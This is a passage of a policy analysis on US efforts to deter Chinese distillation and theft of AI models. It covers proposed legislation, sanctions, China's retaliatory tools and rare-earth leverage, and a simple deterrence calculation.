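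Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July as an open model that anyone could download. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reported that a senior White House official had accused the company of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build it. The Treasury threatened sanctions. Some officials reportedly wanted to go further and ban advanced Chinese models in the United States, but American companies had started using them because they were cheaper and nearly as good. Sanctions on Moonshot also couldn't have taken Kimi K3 away from anyone who had already downloaded it.

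On 8 September, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory and alleged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation. They did not allege that the government ordered or paid for it. If they are right, the government tolerated copying by private companies.

### What the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would do

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) on 15 April. Its authors avoided the question of whether distillation takes a trade secret by defining a new offence, the "model extraction attack". This means extracting a closed model's capabilities without permission in order to build or improve another model, by any one of three methods:

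- getting round access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- using fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials; or
- breaking terms of use that specifically forbid training other models on the answers.

Officials could infer the purpose of the questions without an internal email from the Chinese company. They could rely on the questions' number, pattern and timing, on coordination between accounts, or on a match with another model's development schedule. The bill also covers foreign businesses that knowingly supply accounts to users the developer has excluded because of their location. It exempts services that only disguise users' locations so that they can use the internet freely.

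| When | Who would act | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Within 180 days of the bill becoming law | State Department, with other agencies | Identify the attackers, their account suppliers and any government agencies that helped them |
| Within 210 days | Commerce Department, with other agencies | Report to Congress, with updates each year for three years, and publish advice on defence |
| Within 210 days | The committee that decides Entity List additions | Vote on whether to list companies caught after the first assessment, and their majority-owned affiliates |
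| After an assessment names attackers | State Department | Publish their names on a list for up to five years |
| After an assessment names attackers or account suppliers | The president | Decide whether to block their property |

The committee would have to hold an Entity List vote only on companies that carried out or assisted attacks after the State Department finished its first assessment. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax could therefore avoid a compulsory vote over the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February, provided they stopped before then. This makes sense if the aim is to change conduct, because a company that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to stop. The Commerce Department could still list them for earlier campaigns under its existing powers, and the president could still block their property.

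The public list resembles FATF's grey list of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Banks reacted to the grey list because they risked fines, and the public list carries no such risk, though some banks and customers might still treat it as a warning that sanctions were coming. The bill also has no procedure for a company to earn removal, as Pakistan did from the grey list.

Just Security defends allowing, but not requiring, the president to impose sanctions, because a president who can delay or withhold a penalty can bargain for better behaviour. This is a fair argument, but the events of June show its weakness. The administration already had discretion over the Entity List and chose not to act, apparently for reasons unrelated to whether DeepSeek had changed its behaviour.

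The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April. In May the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated that carrying it out would cost $35 million through 2031. Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In mid-November Hansen was still urging Congress to enact it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reported on 8 December that the House's defence bill now included three bills restricting exports of chips and chipmaking machines. The distillation bill was not among them, and it does not appear to have become law.

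A second, bipartisan bill appeared in October. Its sponsors want the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop guidance on defending against distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The bill would help companies block copying but would not penalise anyone who copied.

### A plan for escalating penalties

The Law Reform Institute author had proposed a more aggressive policy in Just Security in March. The United States would start with moderate penalties and add heavier ones if the Chinese companies kept copying its models. At each stage, it would tell the companies what they had to do to have the penalties eased, such as making commitments it could verify and dismantling their networks of false accounts.

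Under one proposal, the Commerce Department would begin by adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List and refusing nearly all licences to supply them. Large gaps would remain, because Chinese developers can rent American chips in other countries or carry their training data to data centres in Southeast Asia. Some Chinese technology companies have also set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks of being listed. The United States had a rule to cover subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies, but suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

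If listing failed, the president would declare a national emergency over the copying of American AI and create a sanctions programme to address it. American cloud companies could no longer rent computing power to the three developers for training. The Treasury would freeze the assets of executives and engineers who took part, and of the proxy services that supplied the accounts. The government would also consider adding the developers to its lists of Chinese military companies, which would restrict their access to American investors and government contracts.

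Full blocking sanctions on the developers would come last, and would also apply to their subsidiaries. Foreign cloud providers that kept serving them would risk sanctions themselves. That threat could matter more than the asset freeze, because a data centre operator in Malaysia may value access to American chips more than one Chinese customer.

The plan avoids PAIPA, the trade-secret sanctions law, because a model's answers may not qualify as trade secrets. It also makes little use of criminal charges, since the accused would probably stay in China. The plan acknowledges that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, and that sanctions would disrupt foreign businesses that rely on Chinese AI. American companies that had built products on an open Chinese model would also have problems if the US government blocked the model's developer.

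The proxy services look like the most promising targets. A service that sells access to thousands of false accounts matters less politically to Beijing than DeepSeek does, so penalizing it would cause a smaller diplomatic dispute. Its managers also know what they are selling. But new services could replace a penalized one almost as easily as new accounts replaced the ones Anthropic banned.

### China's defence

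China replies that distillation is a normal way to build AI models and that Washington applies a double standard, objecting to learning from someone else's work only when Chinese companies became good at it. American developers routinely distil their own models. They also trained their original models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without asking.

Chinese commentators also question Washington's motives. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-owned *Global Times*, quoted experts who saw the proposed ban as a reaction to the loss of an American monopoly. The experts predicted that restrictions would expose weaknesses in the American industry and fail to stop China's progress.

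The complaint about double standards has some force. Just Security says any serious supporter of sanctions must answer it, and concedes that American laboratories trained on scraped data in ways that may have broken rules. The bill makes the problem worse by treating a breach of a company's terms of use as an attack on the United States. An American developer's contract could forbid training on its models' answers, and the US government could then freeze the assets of a foreign company that broke it. Publishers and artists who object to American scraping have no comparable help from their governments.

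American developers' own use of scraped data may justify scepticism about how much protection a model's answers deserve, but it is a weaker defence of the false accounts. It does not explain why a Chinese company should be free to return under another name after a developer has banned it. A company that distils its own model, or pays for access under terms that permit distillation, doesn't need 24,000 fake accounts. The United States would have a stronger case if it punished deception and left ordinary distillation alone.

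### Why sanctions might not stop distillation

Sokhansanj, who argued that distillation probably does not take a trade secret, also doubts that sanctions would stop it. A company on the Entity List can still query an American model through a foreign intermediary. It needs only an account, which the proxy services supply.

Restricting a company's access to chips could increase its interest in copying. A developer short of computing power can save some of it by learning from another model's answers instead of finding good training methods through its own experiments. Just Security describes distillation as partly a response to American chip controls. An Entity List penalty for distillation would reduce the company's capacity to build models, but it would also make each distilled answer more valuable to it.

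Sanctions on named companies would also leave much of the benefit of copying in place. Once a Chinese laboratory has trained a model on the answers of American models and released it openly, other laboratories can use it without an account at an American company. Just Security cites research that describes this spread from a small number of laboratories to the rest of the Chinese industry.

The threat of the Entity List can do little to deter Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, from distillation, because the Commerce Department already listed the company in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. American developers have since accused it of distillation, and it has continued to build large models. Full blocking sanctions would be a new penalty for Z.AI, but Washington would have to be willing to impose them.

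### What the threats achieved

Little public evidence suggests that the accusations reduced copying. Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges in February, and all but about 3 million belonged to MiniMax. In September, Anthropic linked more than 23 million to Moonshot alone, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI said the same month that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract the reasoning of OpenAI's models.

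Anthropic's two totals may cover periods of different lengths, and the company may have become better at recognising Moonshot's accounts, so the totals don't prove that Moonshot copied more after February. But they are little evidence that exposure made it stop.

The White House had accused Moonshot by name in July, and the Treasury had threatened sanctions. But in late November, Reuters reported that the company had begun distilling models from Google and Meta because OpenAI and Anthropic had made theirs harder to copy. If the report is accurate, Moonshot responded to technical obstacles by switching to easier targets, and continued the distillation that Washington had threatened to punish.

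None of this shows that punishment cannot work, because Washington had not tried it. By mid-October, the Commerce Department had not added any developer to its Entity List for distillation. On 24 November it announced seven additions to the list, all in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. They included companies affiliated with the Singaporean firm Megaspeed and, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. The department cited a significant risk that the seven would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the department did not say any diversion had occurred.

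The department was therefore willing to penalise businesses on suspicion in November, including one owned by a major Chinese company, but it did so to protect chips. A Chinese developer could reasonably conclude that Washington would act against those who helped it get restricted hardware well before it acted over a distilled model.

### The delayed models

The best evidence that anything has slowed distillation comes from the Reuters report of 26 November. Two people familiar with the matter said Z.AI had planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so. One of them attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). A person familiar with Moonshot said safeguards had slowed that company's work too.

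American developers have several ways to make distillation harder. Anthropic looks for patterns of questions that resemble distillation, checks identities more strictly on the routes that fraudsters use most, and is developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training. Such measures don't stop every question, but they can force the distiller to use more accounts, throw away more bad data and wait longer for enough good answers.

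This is at least the beginning of deterrence by denial. Washington had so far imposed no penalties for distillation, so the expected penalty was close to zero. If the safeguards delayed GLM-5.5, they did so without anyone having to prove Z.AI's guilt, persuade an ally or risk a trade war. The result also counts against the argument made in Just Security in March that companies' technical defences could do little more than limit the damage.

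But one anonymous person's account is weak evidence of what caused the delay. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model on which Z.AI built its previous release. Projects of that size run late for many reasons, including chip shortages and failed training runs. An insider might also rather blame American safeguards than the company's own engineers. No one has compared Z.AI with a similar developer that did not distil, so nobody can say when the model would have appeared without the safeguards.

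In the meantime, Z.AI launched GLM-5.4 on 23 November. The model has 750 billion parameters, and the company says a new design lets it match models with at least two or three times as many. If that is true, better engineering has already made up for some of what Z.AI lost.

Moonshot's move to Google's and Meta's models shows how much denial depends on the least protected developer. If OpenAI and Anthropic spend heavily on safeguards, the copying may just move to other companies' models. Developers could protect themselves better by quickly warning one another about false accounts and new tactics. Some already cooperate through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but they limit what they share because they are unsure what competition law allows. The Law Reform Institute has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance like their 2014 statement on cybersecurity,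 in which they told companies that competition law should not prevent them from sharing information about threats. Such guidance would cost much less than sanctions, and its success would not depend on Beijing believing a threat.

The delays are less informative about stolen weights. Distillation is gradual, so a safeguard that blocks half the questions may protect half the model's value, but an intruder who reaches the weights once gets the whole model. The measures that identify suspicious customers would not stop such an intruder.

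### The November rule on overseas computing

A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November could cause longer delays. Chinese developers had been using American chips without importing them by renting space in foreign data centres. The rule requires an export licence to supply American chips to any data centre abroad that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) gives the limit as roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s. Leading developers train their largest models on tens of thousands of such chips.

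The person who blamed safeguards for GLM-5.5's delay said the rule could push the model's release into early 2027 or later. Moonshot depends more on rented computing, and chips abroad were reportedly crucial to Kimi K3. If Moonshot loses all overseas access, it expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more, which would put Kimi K4 around mid-2027. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggested that Chinese models could trail their competitors by up to nine months. Just Security put their average lag since 2023 at about seven months, so even a nine-month lag might be only a modest change.

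These are forecasts made within days of the rule taking effect. They assume the United States can find out who is using the chips in each data centre and will refuse licences when companies apply. Earlier restrictions on chips led Chinese companies to stockpile, smuggle and rent them.

Even if the rule hurts Chinese companies, it will be poor evidence that penalties deter copying, because it applies to them whether or not they have distilled an American model. Moonshot would not get its computing power back by closing its false accounts, and a rival that had never opened any would face the same limit. The standing tariffs on Chinese goods had the same weakness.

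Washington could change that by offering licences to developers that stopped using false accounts and allowed some form of checking. It has not publicly made such an offer. Meanwhile, Moonshot is trying to rent more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.AI has already switched on part of a data centre that runs on Chinese chips.

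## Would a threat to punish a major power be believed?

A threat deters a government only if that government expects the penalty to follow. When the US Treasury threatened Chinese AI companies with sanctions in July 2026, officials in Beijing had already seen the United States drop sanctions over the APT10 hacking campaign in 2018 to protect trade talks, and had just seen it hold off blacklisting DeepSeek. Proving who stole a model would be difficult, but the bigger doubt is whether an American president would risk Chinese retaliation.

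### How investigators trace an intrusion

Investigators start with what the intruders left behind. Network logs show which servers sent commands, and malicious software may share code with tools from earlier break-ins. The intruders' working hours, language settings and choice of targets narrow the search. No single clue proves much, because hackers rent servers in other countries and copy one another's tools. The case is strong when several independent clues point to the same people.

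Mandiant's 2013 report on the group APT1 shows how much evidence a private company can gather linking hackers to a state. Mandiant watched the group connect to its attack servers 1,905 times. More than 97 per cent of the connections came from Shanghai addresses and from computers set to simplified Chinese. Some addresses led to the district where the Chinese army's Unit 61398 had its headquarters, and hackers had reused nicknames that Mandiant could trace across the internet. Mandiant never saw an order from the army, but it argued that the only other explanation was a second large, well-funded group of Chinese hackers working beside the unit's headquarters for years.

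Hackers can also plant false clues. Malicious software that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces of North Korean tools. The Russian security company Kaspersky showed that somebody had forged one of them, and American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack in 2020. A government that had retaliated in the first week might have punished the wrong country.

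Intelligence agencies can do better than private researchers because they may be able to read the hackers' messages or recruit someone who knows them. American agencies rate their confidence in a judgment as low, moderate or high. High confidence means the sources are good and agree with one another, but the judgment can still be wrong.

The best evidence is often the hardest to publish because it can reveal to the accused state which of its computers or officials are compromised. After hackers wrecked Sony Pictures' computer systems in November 2014, the FBI blamed North Korea within four weeks but withheld some of its evidence to protect its sources. Several independent researchers doubted the conclusion, but President Obama imposed new sanctions on North Korea in January 2015. Prosecutors didn't publish a detailed case until September 2018, in a complaint of more than 170 pages against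 a North Korean programmer.

Obama could act so quickly because sanctions, like Entity List additions, require much less proof than a trial.

| Where the accusation is made | What the accuser must show | Can it keep evidence from the accused? |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Reasonable cause to believe that a company has acted against US security or foreign policy interests, or may do so | Yes |
| American criminal court | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt | No, if it relies on that evidence to convict |
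| WTO panel | Enough evidence to establish the claim after the other government has answered it | No, because both governments see what the panel sees |

The low legal standard for sanctions makes it easy for Washington to punish a company, but other governments and foreign businesses may still want proof. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026), a former State Department adviser on China, worries that the evidence in the distillation cases has come from the American developers that say they are the victims. Fedasiuk wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation or another independent body to learn to verify such accusations. An independent check would be at least as useful if a developer said someone had stolen its weights.

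A stolen model could provide some of the proof. If a Chinese company published a model built from stolen weights, the original developer could compare the published weights with its own, and even a retrained copy would probably keep recognisable similarities. That would show who had the model, but not who broke in to get it. If an intelligence service kept the model on its own computers, investigators would have nothing to compare.

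Public proof matters less for deterrence than in court. The Chinese government doesn't need American evidence to know whether it has stolen a model. Before stealing one, it has to guess whether Washington would find out and be sure enough to act. The charges against named officers of Unit 61398 probably made that seem more likely, even if they failed in other ways.

### Rare earths and the retreats of 2025

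China's strongest answer to American pressure is its control of critical minerals. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals needed for the powerful magnets in electric motors, missiles and hard drives. It also dominates the supply of gallium and germanium, which go into chips and optical equipment.

In April 2025 President Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods in steps to 145 per cent. China answered with tariffs of 125 per cent, and on 4 April it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them. Chinese officials granted few licences at first. Carmakers ran short of magnets, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week in May. That month, in Geneva, the United States agreed to cut its new tariffs to 30 per cent and China agreed to cut its own to 10 per cent.

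China still issued licences slowly. The United States responded by restricting sales of chip-design software, jet-engine parts and ethane to China, then lifted the restrictions in the summer after China promised to speed up its approvals.

The two governments had a similar exchange that autumn. At the end of September the Commerce Department announced that the Entity List would also cover any company at least half owned by listed parties. Ten days later China announced much wider controls, which would have applied even to some foreign-made products containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff. When he met Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October, he dropped the tariff and China agreed to delay its new licensing rules, according to Malay Mail's *Washington pauses punishing Chinese hackers on rare earths deal* (2025). The United States also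 suspended the ownership rule for a year.

The minerals were only one reason for the American retreat in May. Tariffs of 145 per cent had also nearly stopped some trade, and financial markets had fallen sharply before any factory ran out of magnets. The October deal is better evidence of China's leverage, because Washington gave up an export control in return for the suspension of a Chinese one. China also made concessions, so neither episode was a complete American defeat. But a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that restricting rare earths gets results within weeks.

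China has kept that leverage in reserve. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that rare-earth shipments were still far below their earlier level in November 2026. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, said his country had learned not to fulfil its side of a promise all at once. China is also renewing its concessions for short periods. *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (Wang, 2026) reports that China's ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is suspended only until 27 January 2027.

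China's leverage should weaken as other countries open rare-earth mines and refineries. Each Chinese restriction gives them another reason to pay for supplies that would otherwise be too expensive. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price. But Just Security cites research that the United States still lacks meaningful capacity to separate the heavier rare earths. Building that capacity takes years, so an American threat over AI theft would be easier to believe in 2030 than it is now.

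### The shelved Salt Typhoon sanctions

On 3 December 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Washington had dropped plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over Salt Typhoon, the hacking campaign against telecommunications companies. The newspaper cited American officials who said the administration wanted to protect the October truce and would introduce no major new export controls against China. The White House did not immediately comment, and Reuters could not verify the report.

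There are good reasons to believe the report anyway. The Treasury declined to comment on the pause. A US official quoted in Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) answered the criticism without denying the report, saying that the administration wanted good trade relations "without compromising on our national and economic security". Later that month, the administration found that China had used unfair practices in its chip industry but put off any additional tariffs until at least mid-2027, according to Bloomberg's *US Holds Off on New Chinese Chip Tariffs Amid Trump-Xi Truce* (2025).

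Critics said the retreat would encourage more hacking. Just Security's *America's Cyber Retreat Is Undermining Indo-Pacific Security* (2025) argued that it sent the wrong message to Beijing and to the Asian allies that Chinese hackers also attack. Matt Pearl, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, was less alarmed. He told Axios that earlier administrations had also held back during trade negotiations, and that indictments, visa restrictions and offensive cyber operations remained available. He thought the pause would be unfortunate if it was more than a short-term tactical decision.

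Salt Typhoon is an imperfect test of how Washington would respond to the theft of an AI model. The hackers were spying on officials, which the United States regards as normal, and the planned sanctions would have punished a government ministry. Washington would have a better justification for punishing commercial theft, and it could target a company instead. But the hackers reportedly got into Trump's own phone and that of his vice president, JD Vance. If the United States would not risk a trade dispute over that, it might not risk one over a company's loss.

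Officials treated some commercial targets with similar caution. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the American panel had approved listing DeepSeek and the other companies in 2025, months before the delay became public. One of them was ChangXin Memory Technologies, the chipmaker at the centre of the alleged Samsung leaks. Chinese experts told the state-owned newspaper that the delay was "a positive signal".

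### The rule on affiliates

While the ownership rule is suspended, a listed company can still order chips through a new subsidiary. So Washington got the truce partly by weakening one of its main penalties for companies that steal or copy technology.

The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. The US government extended it to 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The rule will then come back into force unless Washington extends the suspension again.

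China renewed several of its own suspensions at the same time, including those on port fees and some tariffs (Ma, 2026, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*). Each government can therefore see what it would face if it ended the truce. That may preserve the truce, but it also makes any new penalty for theft look like a decision about the whole trading relationship.

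### What the 2026 summits produced

The White House suggested that Trump would raise the copying of American AI with Xi. On 23 July his press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said she imagined the issue would be "of high importance" to the president, according to Prokerala's *China AI theft may feature in Trump-Xi talks* (2026). The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reported that accusations of copying were still among the main disputes a week before the September summit.

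Trump and Xi agreed in Washington on 24 September to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also discussed American shortages of rare earths and lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

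Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Neither summit appears to have produced a public commitment on stealing or copying AI models.

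In 2015, reports of coming sanctions helped Obama obtain a promise from Xi within weeks. In 2026, the Treasury made its threat two months before Xi's visit to Washington and got no comparable promise. China may no longer have believed such threats, or may have thought it could respond by restricting mineral exports. But the requests were also different. In 2015, China had to renounce state hacking, which it denied doing, whereas a promise about distillation would restrict private companies whose methods the Chinese government publicly defends. Trump may also have chosen to use his leverage on farm exports and rare earths instead. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, less than a month before the truce expires.

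### China's laws for striking back

China has spent several years building legal tools that resemble American sanctions. Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 applies when a foreign country takes what China considers discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens or organisations. The government can list people and organisations that helped design or carry out those measures. It can then refuse them visas, freeze their property in China and forbid anyone in China to deal with them. Those listed cannot appeal to a court.

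Companies may also be unable to comply with both the law and foreign sanctions. The law forbids organisations and individuals to carry out discriminatory foreign measures, and lets Chinese victims sue those that do. Suppose the United States froze the assets of a Chinese AI developer, and an American bank with a branch in Shanghai closed the developer's account. The bank would be obeying American law, but the developer could ask a Chinese court to make the bank pay compensation.

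China's regulations on foreign-related intellectual property disputes, in force since 1 May 2025, apply the same approach to accusations of theft. They allow countermeasures against a country that uses such disputes as a pretext to contain China, and forbid helping that country carry out discriminatory measures. Anyone who sends evidence from China to a foreign court must also comply with Chinese rules on state secrets, data and export controls. An American developer trying to prove that a Chinese company was using its stolen model might need documents or witnesses from inside China, so these rules could protect a thief even if China never imposed a countermeasure.

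Micron had already found that a Chinese company accused of theft could retaliate in court. It sued the chipmakers UMC and Fujian Jinhua over stolen memory technology in December 2017. They sued Micron for patent infringement in Fujian, Jinhua's home province, and in July 2018 a court there temporarily banned sales of some Micron products in China. Micron said the products accounted for about 1 per cent of its revenue. Even so, other companies with Chinese customers could see that accusing a Chinese company might cost them sales.

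The Chinese government's countermeasures have often been mild. In December 2025 it used the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law against American companies and individuals involved in arms sales to Taiwan. The law firm WilmerHale wrote in *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire* (2026) that it expected the effect to be largely symbolic. Arms manufacturers usually have little business in China to lose.

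China can do more harm with its trade blacklists. In April 2025 it barred 11 American entities from trading with China or making new investments there (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms*, 2026). It also banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to 16 others (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026). Both measures are now suspended until January. According to Xu's *China vows to pursue US tariff cuts while decrying ‘malicious’ trade acts* (2026), China placed new restrictions on American companies in June 2026 and justified them as a response to a Pentagon blacklist.

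China's commerce ministry made a similar threat over distillation on 27 July 2026, six days after Bessent first threatened sanctions. It accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" and promised "all necessary measures" against any action that substantively harmed Chinese interests, according to AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026). The ministry did not say what the measures would be. Moonshot, the company at the centre of the dispute, said its new model owed its performance to original design changes.

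American AI developers would probably suffer little from Chinese retaliation, because they sell almost nothing in China. Carmakers, chip companies and arms manufacturers that need Chinese materials would suffer more. They would have reason to ask Washington to back down, much as American manufacturers that used Toshiba's components did in 1987.

### The charge of hypocrisy

China also argues that the United States has no standing to complain. Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 showed that the United States had spied on foreign companies as well as governments, and that the National Security Agency had targeted the network of Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, replied by drawing the usual American distinction between spying for the government and spying for companies.

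There is no good public evidence that the NSA passed Petrobras's secrets to an American oil company. But the US government could use what it learned in economic negotiations. Governments that had been targets of American spying had little reason to care whether American officials or American companies read the documents.

A more recent complaint is that American AI companies trained their models on other people's work. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Just Security reports that Elon Musk, whose company competes with Anthropic, called it "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale".

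Fedasiuk uses the settlement as a defence, arguing that authors could sue Anthropic in an American court and win money, but no court will make Moonshot pay for copying Anthropic's model. This is a good reason for governments to step in where courts can't. It is a weaker answer to a Chinese novelist or a small publisher who cannot afford to sue in California.

The details of the lawsuit help Washington more. The judge ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use under American copyright law, and the settlement concerned copies Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries. Ordinary distillation differs from distillation through false accounts in a similar way.

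China's commerce ministry says American companies also distil Chinese models, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). They probably do, but many leading Chinese models are free to download under licences that permit wide reuse. Fedasiuk would treat distilling openly released models as fair competition, whichever country the companies come from.

Hypocrisy does not in itself make a threat less believable, because a hypocritical state can still freeze bank accounts. Its main effect is to give third countries an excuse to stay out of the dispute. But even after Snowden's leaks, twelve allies condemned Chinese hacking in December 2018, though they risked much less by making a public statement than they would have by imposing sanctions.

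### Why penalties for companies are easier to believe

Most of this evidence suggests that very large threats would not be believed. If an American president threatened a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods over one stolen model, few people in Beijing would expect him to keep it in place for long, because it would hurt American importers and risk another shortage of rare earths. The United States is still willing to tax Chinese goods, and China Daily reported that it added a 12.5 per cent tariff under Section 301 in July 2026. But a standing tariff, like those imposed since 2018, applies whether or not China steals, so it does little to discourage theft.

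Sanctions on a single company put much less trade at risk, and the United States kept imposing them during the truce. It imposed the Ding sanctions in October 2026. In November it blacklisted the seven companies in South-East Asia and issued its broader rule on overseas computing, which the law firm Wiley summarises in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

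China objected but did not end the truce. It renewed the suspension of its trade measures on 9 November, after the Ding sanctions, and extended the pause on its gallium and germanium ban on the day Washington announced the seven listings. The rule that provoked China's October 2025 controls was much wider because it threatened the subsidiaries of every listed Chinese company at once. It therefore seems that China tolerates narrow penalties but would restrict mineral exports if penalties covered much of its economy.

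This interpretation rests on about a year of events and could be wrong. The companies linked to Ding were small, and China renewed its concessions for only two months, so it may be waiting. Nobody has yet tested how China would respond to full sanctions on DeepSeek or Moonshot, which are a source of national pride for many Chinese people.

Fedasiuk thinks such sanctions could still hurt a company by cutting it off from Western businesses, the customers Chinese developers are trying hardest to win. He would base the penalty on fraud or theft, not on the quality of the company's model, so that honest competitors would not be punished. He accepts that a determined company could work through third countries, but expects that to be slower and more costly. China Daily reports that nearly 200 American start-ups have asked Washington not to cut off access to open Chinese models.

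Joint action would make a penalty on a company harder to evade. A developer that loses its American customers can look for others in Europe and Japan, unless those governments exclude it too. China would also find it harder to single out one country for retaliation. If it cut off minerals to all the participating countries, its own exporters would lose several large markets and the buyers would hurry to find other suppliers.

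Allies have often agreed on who was responsible for a hack without agreeing on a penalty. In July 2021 the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and others criticised China over the hacking of Microsoft's Exchange email software, but none of them imposed sanctions for it. In March 2024 Britain and the United States went further and both sanctioned a company in Wuhan that Washington called a front for the Ministry of State Security. But those sanctions were for spying on politicians and critical infrastructure, and they involved only two countries and one small company.

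Smaller allies also have more to fear from retaliation. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, because it feared losing the company's technology. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers warned that they might have to stop production. The Dutch government suspended its order in November, after China began allowing shipments again. After seeing this, allied governments would probably want American sanctions in force and some guarantee of replacement supplies before they helped punish a Chinese AI company.

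## How large would the penalty for stealing model weights have to be?

A penalty for stealing model weights would usually have to cost the thief several times what the weights are worth, because the thief has a good chance of escaping it. Sanctions on a single company are a smaller penalty than a tariff on a whole country, but they can deter more because the threat is more credible.

### The deterrence condition

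Before a thief pays anything, the victim must notice the attempt, trace it to the right government and decide to respond. The earlier comparison of punishment with denial treated all this as one probability. It helps to separate the evidence from the decision, so let

- *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds;
- *G* be what the weights are worth to the thief;
- *p* be the chance that the victim detects the attempt and attributes it correctly;
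- *q* be the chance that the victim then imposes the penalty; and
- *L* be the loss the penalty causes the thief.

On average, an attempt brings the thief *s* × *G* and costs it *p* × *q* × *L*. Punishment deters a thief who weighs only these averages when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *s* × *G*.

Dividing both sides by *p* × *q* gives the amount the penalty must exceed. The figures below are illustrative because nobody knows the real probabilities.

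| Case | *s* | *G* | *p* | *q* | *L* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | $2 billion | 0.5 | 0.3 | about $6.7 billion |
| More valuable model | 0.5 | $20 billion | 0.5 | 0.3 | about $67 billion |
| Better security | 0.1 | $2 billion | 0.5 | 0.3 | about $1.3 billion |
| More reliable response | 0.5 | $2 billion | 0.5 | 0.8 | $2.5 billion |

In the starting case, an attempt is worth $1 billion to the thief on average. The victim identifies the thief half the time and punishes 30 per cent of the thieves it identifies, so the chance of punishment is 15 per cent. To deter the attempt, the penalty would have to be at least $1 billion divided by 0.15, or about $6.7 billion.

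The United States can impose losses of that size, but *L* includes only the additional losses that result from the theft, so existing US tariffs on China don't count.

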